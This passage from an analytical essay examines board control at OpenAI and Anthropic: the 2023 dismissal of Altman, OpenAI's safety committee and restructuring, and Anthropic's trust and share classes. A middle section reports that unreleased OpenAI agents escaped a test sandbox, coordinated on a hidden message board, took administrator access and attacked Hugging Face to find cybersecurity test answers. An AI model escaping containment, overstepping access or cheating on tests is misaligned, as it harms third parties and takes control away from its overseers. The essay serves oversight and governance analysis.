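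Even a director who cared only about safety could have preferred to settle, since Altman would have been building advanced AI either way and the charity could supervise him only at OpenAI. In the earlier worked example, executives had to replace a director to get past her veto. At OpenAI they could also leave, and the directors' protection from removal did not make leaving any harder.

Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He owned about $4 billion of its shares, but testified that he hadn't been worried about losing them.

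### A dispute over safety, honesty or method

Some people at the time thought the board had acted because Altman was moving too fast. The best evidence for this from that weekend is a text message from Murati to Altman, reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She told him the directors didn't care if everyone quit, and just didn't want him in control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). But this was her summary of what they thought, sent in the middle of the night during a negotiation.

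Most other evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. Shear looked into the reasons before he took the job and said publicly that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Former directors said under oath that they dismissed him for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati, whose own complaints were about management, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Altman denied misleading people, and DW reported that he told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

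The outside investigation reached a similar conclusion about the board's motives. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by OpenAI, examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. A summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It said the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct had not required it. It also said they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

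Taylor and Summers supervised this investigation. They had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. OpenAI never published the full report, and Zilis criticized the firm for not telling the public what had happened. Still, the summary agrees with the directors' testimony that they had lost confidence in Altman.

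The summary's clean separation of trust from safety is harder to accept. McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to her decision, and four involved either safety reviews or the attempt to appoint a safety specialist. A board can't enforce a safety rule if it doesn't know whether the company has followed it. Yet none of the directors has said that Altman was about to release a model they considered too dangerous. They were trying to restore their ability to supervise him, not to delay anything.

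There were also personal quarrels. In October 2023 Altman reduced Sutskever's responsibilities, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), and Sutskever later took his concerns to the board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues during the crisis that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. Resentment might explain why Sutskever spoke up when he did, but it doesn't explain why three outside directors believed him.

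The directors prepared badly for dismissing Altman. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. One person familiar with the directors' thinking told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the directors hadn't expected so many employees to rally to Altman so quickly. They had also relied on Murati to reassure the staff without making sure that she would. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati said the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

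Secrecy was part of the problem. Sutskever feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to end them. The directors therefore couldn't consult Microsoft, sound out the other executives or prepare a full explanation for employees without risking a leak. Even after the dismissal they published no evidence. Publishing it would probably have exposed their sources. A better explanation might have won over some employees, but much of it would have relied on second-hand reports.

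The court never decided which of these accounts was right. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury didn't consider whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled his board. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). The trial is useful here mainly because people directly involved in the events testified under oath, though often two years or more afterward and with reputations to defend.

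### Who chose the new directors

In his original complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, Musk called the new directors "compliant allies handpicked by Altman and blessed by Microsoft." The evidence at trial supports some of this. On November 21, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire published many of the names after the court released a less redacted version of the texts.

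| Candidate | Who raised the name or commented | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott and Nadella | Scott replied "strong, strong no"; Nadella objected to her ties to a competitor |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him | Nadella objected to his ties to a competitor |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined the board in March 2024 |
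| Leslie Kilgore, former Netflix executive | Smith suggested her | Scott considered her "very reasonable" |
| Larry Summers | Altman included him in a proposed board | Smith thought him "too risky" because he was "so mercurial"; joined anyway |

The Microsoft executives suggested at least eight other people, most of them current or former business leaders, and Scott half-jokingly offered to take a seat himself. Microsoft had no formal right to approve or reject any candidate. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. But Altman needed Microsoft's support, and he asked its executives whether they could "live with" the final three.

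Altman had to compromise on the new board. He told the Microsoft executives that he would accept Summers to save the company, but called the arrangement "bullshit." D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him five days earlier, kept his seat. The old directors had bargaining power because nobody could lawfully replace them without their agreement.

Taylor was closer to what Altman had wanted all along, and Altman had proposed him during the earlier search. D'Angelo had interviewed him then. McCauley, who admitted that her memory of the interview was imperfect, recalled that Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. She doubted that he could judge Altman impartially. Taylor could have met the usual tests of independence despite this friendship. He became chair of the board that had to decide what to do about the investigation.

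The objections to candidates in the published messages concerned competitors and temperament. Nobody rejected a candidate for worrying too much or too little about AI. But none of the people Nadella suggested came from a safety background. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. People who see no need for safety specialists can simply leave them off a list of candidates, so nobody has to veto them.

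The earlier search for directors provides better evidence that views on AI risk mattered. The board had four safety researchers to consider, and Toner says Altman resisted adding one of them. But he may have thought that such a fast-growing company needed commercial experience, and he has not had to explain publicly why he objected to each researcher. The deadlock kept all four off the board whether or not he disliked their opinions.

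The settlement also kept one of the directors who had dismissed Altman and removed others. D'Angelo stayed, so voting against Altman didn't automatically force a director out. Toner and McCauley, who had the clearest ties to people worried about AI risk, left. Their views may have been a reason, but so may Toner's paper, their lack of experience running large companies, or the need for at least one person whom both sides would accept. CNBC noted the change in directors' backgrounds at the time, and The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* reported that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the new directors came mainly from business and technology.

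Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. Zico Kolter, a specialist in AI safety, joined that August. Christiano, one of the four researchers the old board had failed to appoint, joined the charity's board almost three years after the crisis.

### What one case can show about a mission-minded board

OpenAI's board showed that directors of a successful AI company can act against its chief executive. Four directors dismissed Altman a year after ChatGPT had made him famous, when he would have had the most bargaining power in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. Three of them had no job at the company to lose. The fourth, Sutskever, led its research on controlling very powerful AI, yet he changed sides within days. Someone ranking the four by their public commitment to safety might well have put him first.

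The case is much weaker evidence of how often such boards succeed. Even if they won half of all conflicts with their chief executives, the first conflict outsiders heard about would have an even chance of ending in defeat. The true success rate could also be higher than the public record suggests, because a chief executive who gives way to his directors in private has no reason to announce it. This board also made mistakes that another might avoid. It had not found a successor committed to the job, prepared an explanation for the staff or reached an understanding with its largest investor.

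Other companies can learn more from how the directors lost than from the loss itself. The directors controlled a legal entity, but they could not stop employees from leaving or Microsoft from using much of the technology. A board chosen for the same mission would be stronger if no outside company had both the rights and the money to take over the work. It would also need some of the staff to believe its reasons. The employees who signed the letter did so even though their company had told them for years that its mission came before profit.

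## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee with power to halt releases

In October 2025, almost two years after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which made it easier to raise money. It also renamed the charity that controlled the business the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent about a year reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made written commitments so that they would not oppose it. Several of these commitments concern who can stop the release of a dangerous model, and on what grounds.

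### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that this power isn't exclusive. Someone else may be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, though only the Foundation can appoint a replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes for directors. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such clear veto when Unilever sold the rights to their brand in Israel.

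When OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two considerations. An OpenAI director who votes to delay a model on safety grounds therefore does not have to justify the cost to investors.

But OpenAI's mission is only to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A pro-acceleration director could vote for a risky release because she thinks it will speed up medical research, without considering stockholders at all. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings had always included the word "safely" until the filing released in November 2025. The agreement left the mission in the charity's founding document unchanged, so the shorter wording may have little legal effect.

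The Foundation is also a stockholder, with a stake worth close to $200 billion in 2026. A delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it has said it will spend in a year. The ban on considering stockholders' interests presumably covers the Foundation's own shares, but a director could easily come to see that loss as a loss to the mission.

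The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. According to OpenAI (2024), the board set up the committee in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Now the committee's chair can't be a director of the company, and the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models," even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment.

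### Who decides on an ordinary release

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, leaves ordinary decisions to management. According to Stokel-Walker, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can overrule that decision.

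It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has to hold back a model until the committee agrees to its release. The agreement with California mentions an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but leaves the details to a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice. In many other cases, he said, its requests for information or data before its "final review" had also delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back. His reference to a final review suggests that OpenAI normally waits for the committee, whatever the contract requires.

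This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI releases, and Kolter gave it under oath. The requests for data are an encouraging sign that its members look closely at the models. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. They also don't know how many it reviewed, and delaying two models out of five is much stricter than delaying two out of fifty.

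Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it has never asked for a major sacrifice. A week's delay to finish a missing test does the company little harm, and an executive would gain nothing by fighting it. Their response to a long delay of a model that a rival was about to match would be much better evidence of whether they respect the committee's authority.

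### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hundreds of these agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

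OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table combines Not For Private Gain's chronology, drawn mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures, with a detail from *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Began exchanging messages on an improvised message board | One team noticed that month but didn't understand its significance |
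| Late May | Escaped from the test environment | Saw the escapes and let the evaluation run |
| June 27 | Continued their suspicious activity | Linked it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| July 4 | Crashed an internal server | Repaired it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| A weekend in July | Attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Didn't notice |
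| July 16 | – | Still didn't know its models were responsible when Hugging Face announced the attack |
| July 21 | – | Disclosed that its models were responsible |

The agents started using the message board the day Kolter testified. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. The damage was limited, but Booth points out that it could have been much worse if the agents had broken into a hospital or a power grid.

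OpenAI has software that scans models' written reasoning for misbehavior, but it admitted that it had not run it on the evaluations in question. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed in its technical report that the agents had got into other organizations' systems.

### What the committee may have known

No public evidence shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a reasonable job for the committee, but its members may have to examine their own part in what went wrong.

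The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but in this case there was no release to halt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have demanded stronger safeguards or an end to the tests, but only if it knew about the escapes.

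Kolter is entitled to see everything the company regularly sends its board, and anything else the board receives about AI safety. This helps if managers tell the directors something and leave him out, but not if the directors never hear about it either. In June 2026, the employees who investigated the agents' activity apparently didn't think it serious enough to stop the evaluation, so Altman may not have known much more than Kolter did. He therefore wasn't necessarily keeping a flaw from his board, as the chief executive does in Adams and Ferreira's model.

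To solve this problem, the committee needed either a rule that staff must report every escape to it, however minor it seemed, or its own people with access to the tests. Choosing more cautious directors would not have been enough. A court applying the *Caremark* decision might ask what system of this kind OpenAI had.

### What has happened since

OpenAI says it first saw the incident as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks." It built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained access to other organizations' systems during tests in misconfigured environments. OpenAI's case was more serious, but a different board might have faced a similar incident.

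On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and refused to give his office detailed information. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had investigated it openly.

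Bonta sued under California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws and did not need to prove that OpenAI had broken the 2025 agreement. But the case could reveal more about the committee than OpenAI has. Its members either didn't know about most of the 80 incidents, and so knew little about the company they were overseeing, or did know and will have to explain why the tests continued.

The incident also showed how much it matters which of OpenAI's promises the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework.

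| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Models that reach a critical level of capability | OpenAI must stop developing them further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside testers | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |

The model mainly responsible for the attack was internal, so the promises that most clearly applied to it were the voluntary ones in the Preparedness Framework.

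On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, a point for which neither document had properly prepared the company. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, didn't specify what safeguards such a model needed. In August, OpenAI had paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs while it moved them to more secure systems, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28.

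Directors' beliefs matter most in a situation like this, where directors have no rule to apply, but outsiders don't know what part the committee played. The same is true of a decision in late September. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of a new Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized. The committee could have insisted on this, or Altman could have decided it himself. California was already investigating OpenAI, so releasing a model with that flaw would have been unusually risky for the company as well as for the public.

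The company's first annual report on its mission might have answered some of these questions, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The agreement requires a public report at least once a year but sets no date, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around the end of October.

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors could give the committee the independent information it seems to have lacked, especially if they can report to it without going through management.

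### Nine directors on both boards

By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance." The overlap has some advantages, since the Foundation's directors learn about the business firsthand and can't easily claim afterward that the company withheld information from them.

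But with nine people on both boards, the Foundation is mostly supervising itself. If the company's directors approve a risky release, the people with the power to replace them are largely the same people. This is the opposite of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful in foundation-owned companies. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The agreement requires them to take annual training, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide, on their separate duties to the charity and the company.

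Several directors also do business with OpenAI. On July 21, the day it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the American bank BNY, both prominent OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a large customer. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors at that time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

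A customer may still be a strict director. A bank has good reason to fear models that can break into well-protected systems, and Vélez and Vince may understand that danger better than most. But a customer who has built products on OpenAI's models also wants better ones to arrive on time. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's own board decide whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgment.

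OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and probably chose Vélez and Vince for their experience running large financial companies, whatever their views on AI risk. Each seat a board fills for ordinary business reasons makes the remaining seats more important to anyone who wants a pro-safety director.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano took one of those seats on September 9, joining the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people want, and he is a former trustee of Anthropic's trust.

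The OpenAI Foundation was unusually open about choosing him partly for his views on AI risk. In its announcement, the Foundation praised him for taking seriously the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe, called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said it was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions."

The timing makes the appointment harder to interpret. The agreement gave OpenAI until late October to have a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board. California had just announced its investigation, and OpenAI was under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face attack. The *OpenAI Report Card* described the appointment as closer to a public relations move than to proactive governance.

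The deadline explains why OpenAI acted, but not why it chose Christiano. It could have met the requirement by taking an existing director off the company's board, which seems to be how the agreement was meant to work. That would have reduced the overlap without adding a critic. Instead, OpenAI kept the overlapping directors and added someone who has long worried publicly about AI. His appointment is therefore some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but the company gave up little control because he has only one of eleven votes.

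Christiano has remained outspoken since he joined. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that because companies train models by rewarding high scores, the models are learning to cheat to get them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in search of test answers did something similar.

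A director who says this in public two months after joining is clearly not telling colleagues what they want to hear. We can't tell from his warning how he would vote, since he might want OpenAI to release a model that helps researchers prevent a takeover. But by Che and Kartik's reasoning, his beliefs give him a strong reason to look for evidence of danger.

Christiano also advises the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he has agreed that in his government work he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of any company's models. He can still take part in the committee's decisions. But putting a rare expert on a company's board can weaken oversight elsewhere, since the government can no longer use one of its best-known specialists to evaluate models.

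### What one or two directors can do

Kolter and Christiano are the only directors of the Foundation who don't also sit on the company's board. The safety committee's other members sit on both boards. If the committee halted the release of a valuable model, the Foundation's board could change the committee's membership, and Kolter and Christiano would have only two of the eleven votes. The agreement requires the Foundation to tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't guarantee any member's seat.

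The committee's members also have little time, because they all serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization." Reading the messages and files that the agents exchanged before and during the Hugging Face attack would take nearly 1,200 hours at one message or file a minute. Directors would never do that themselves, but somebody independent of management should be able to check a sample and tell them what it contains.

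The agreement offers a remedy, though the Foundation may not be using it. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research and model access that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much is necessary, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least four colleagues to insist on this help. Staff borrowed from the company would still depend on its executives for their careers, so the committee would do better to hire some of its own.

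Even without staff, two well-informed directors can ask for a missing test, and Kolter's testimony suggests that such questions do delay releases. The two can also explain a technical danger to colleagues who know more about banking than AI. That may change the outcome when the committee's other members are undecided, but it is less likely to when a delay would cost billions of dollars and most of the others have already made up their minds.

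They could also resign. If Christiano left and said publicly that OpenAI was ignoring a serious danger, employees, customers and California's attorney general would probably take notice. Executives may be more careful with him because of that possibility than because of his single vote. But he could only do this once, and he might not be free to reveal the evidence. OpenAI would then need another director who sat only on the Foundation's board, but the agreement doesn't require that person to be worried about AI.

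## Anthropic: a trust that chooses most of the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the company's directors. In October 2026 no trustee was also a director, whereas at OpenAI most of the people who supervise the company for the Foundation also sit on the company's board. An Anthropic trustee who thinks the board has approved a dangerous release therefore doesn't have to judge her own vote, but usually she can respond only by helping to choose different directors.

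### Who chooses whom

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen new members "in consultation with Anthropic," according to the company's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. Consultation could mean anything from a courtesy call to something close to a veto. The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the board supervises the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company he runs therefore has some say in who elects most of the directors who are supposed to control him.

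Until the company sold shares to the public, other stockholders elected the remaining three directors. The three are Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that some of the company's suppliers also bought shares, including Google, which invested about $10 billion, and the chip maker Broadcom, which invested about $1 billion. These purchases gave the investors little influence over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

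| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
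| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% lets them fill every board seat the trust doesn't. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth nearly $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the special share would let them keep control even if they gave away almost everything.

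Public shareholders get a real say only if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, which then follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly.

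This structure protects Anthropic's managers from impatient investors, which could make it easier for them to accept a costly delay. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the board may have to overrule. In Rogoff's model, the founders correspond to the government that made the promise, and the Class F share makes their position more secure. Whether anyone can hold them to that promise depends on the trust's four seats.

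### The seat that decides who has a majority

The trust must name one of its four directors as a "designated" director. If the trust proposes someone for that seat, or wants to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. TechCrunch reported on this rule in October, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) summarizes its account in Chinese. The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares.

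Control of a single seat matters because the directors the trust elected outnumber the others by only one. If those four directors all wanted to delay a model and the other three all wanted to release it, replacing one of the four with someone who favored release would give the majority to release.

| Trust's designated seat | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled by a director who favors delay | 4 | 3 | Delayed |
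| Empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| Filled by a director who favors release | 3 | 4 | Released |

The rule for ties in the second row comes from the charter in force before the listing, which *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines. That charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the rule still applies, an empty trust seat favors Amodei. The rule would also weaken the *Responsible Scaling Policy*'s requirement that the board approve a release when the case for it rests heavily on marginal risk, because the chief executive could break a tie in favor of approval, though the trust would still have to agree.

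The employees' vote also protects a designated director from the trust. If she began siding with management on every release, the trustees might want to replace her, and the committee could require them to win the employees' vote first.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows this, and KSL reports that Anthropic counts as controlled because of the trust's power over the board.

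The threat of losing the staff decided the conflict at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's rules give its employees a vote, which has some advantages. The question would be defined, employees might hear both sides first, and they wouldn't have to threaten to leave. Many of them joined because of the company's safety mission and might support the trustees against the founders. But their savings are often tied to the share price, their managers run the company, and they would know the founders far better than they knew five part-time trustees. Nobody can say how they would vote, because no such vote has become public.

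### How stockholders can overrule the trustees

Trustees serve short terms, so their colleagues can drop one fairly easily by not re-electing her. Removing the whole trust is harder because it takes a supermajority of stockholders. When Anthropic described the design in 2023, it said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, call the stockholders' power to remove it a failsafe against the trustees' actions. They also write that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can sue to enforce the trust's terms.

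Jesse Fried and his coauthor prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because investors can end it, according to Fortune (2026), though they don't think it resolves the conflict between the mission and investors' interests. The November listing complicates their argument. Reports have put the eventual threshold for ending the arrangement at 85%. If that is right, and the founders' special share counts towards it, investors angry about a delay couldn't end it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders have the other 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

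Outsiders have had trouble finding the exact rule for overriding the trust. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other stockholders do so, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. In early October 2026, that agreement was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trustees to fill their board seats in particular ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, similarly criticized the secrecy two weeks later.

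It also describes the trust as able to block important decisions, though this power is mainly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They do have a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's directors by selling the part of the business they had made a decision about. Anthropic's trustees would at least hear of a similar plan, but to stop it they would have to work through the directors they had elected.

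### From AI safety researchers to a central banker

Anthropic describes the trustees in its prospectus as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." The first five trustees fitted this description quite well.

Paul Christiano was the trustee most clearly chosen partly for his views on AI risk, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zach Robinson ran an organization at the center of effective altruism. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government on security. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that delivers health programs in poor countries. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar. Many effective altruists give through GiveWell. So at least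 three of the five, including the chair, came from the overlapping circles of effective altruism and people concerned about AI risk.

By October 2026 only Shah remained. The other three sitting trustees had quite different careers, and the fifth seat was empty.

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health and charity evaluation |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute; former adviser to Senator John McCain |
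| Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026 | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026 | Harvard physicist; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security |

When Stubbs joined the trust, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the planned listing would put increasing pressure on the company's unusual structure. Bernanke dealt with similar pressure when he ran the Federal Reserve, which politicians regularly wanted to influence, and economists who study central banks would recognize the trust's problem. His experience there does not show how dangerous he thinks AI is.

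The four directors the trust has elected come from even further outside AI safety. None had made a career of studying AI risk, though the trust's first members included a leading safety researcher. Jay Kreps, who joined in 2024, co-founded the data software company Confluent. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and is now Anthropic's lead independent director. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in Donald Trump's White House. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

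### Is it a safety body or a good governance body?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and worries about its risks, criticizes these choices in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He thinks the trust will effectively run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but says it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." He seems to mean that the trustees would probably catch self-dealing or reckless management, as any competent board should, but that nobody chose them for their willingness to stop a model.

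The trust's membership in October 2026 supports him. AI safety was the only one of the four kinds of expertise in the prospectus in which no sitting trustee had made their main career. Trustees also appear to be chosen less for their beliefs than they were in the first search, judging by the reasons Anthropic gave for Cuéllar's appointment.

Anthropic can reply that some of the risks it worries about aren't technical. In 2023 it listed national security, large economic disruption and threats to humanity as possible harms from AI. A former central banker knows more about economic disruption than almost any AI researcher, and a physicist who advises the government on security should be able to question a technical claim. The trustees' main task is also to choose directors and decide whether they are doing their job, not to test models, and Anthropic can hire safety researchers to explain the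 evidence.

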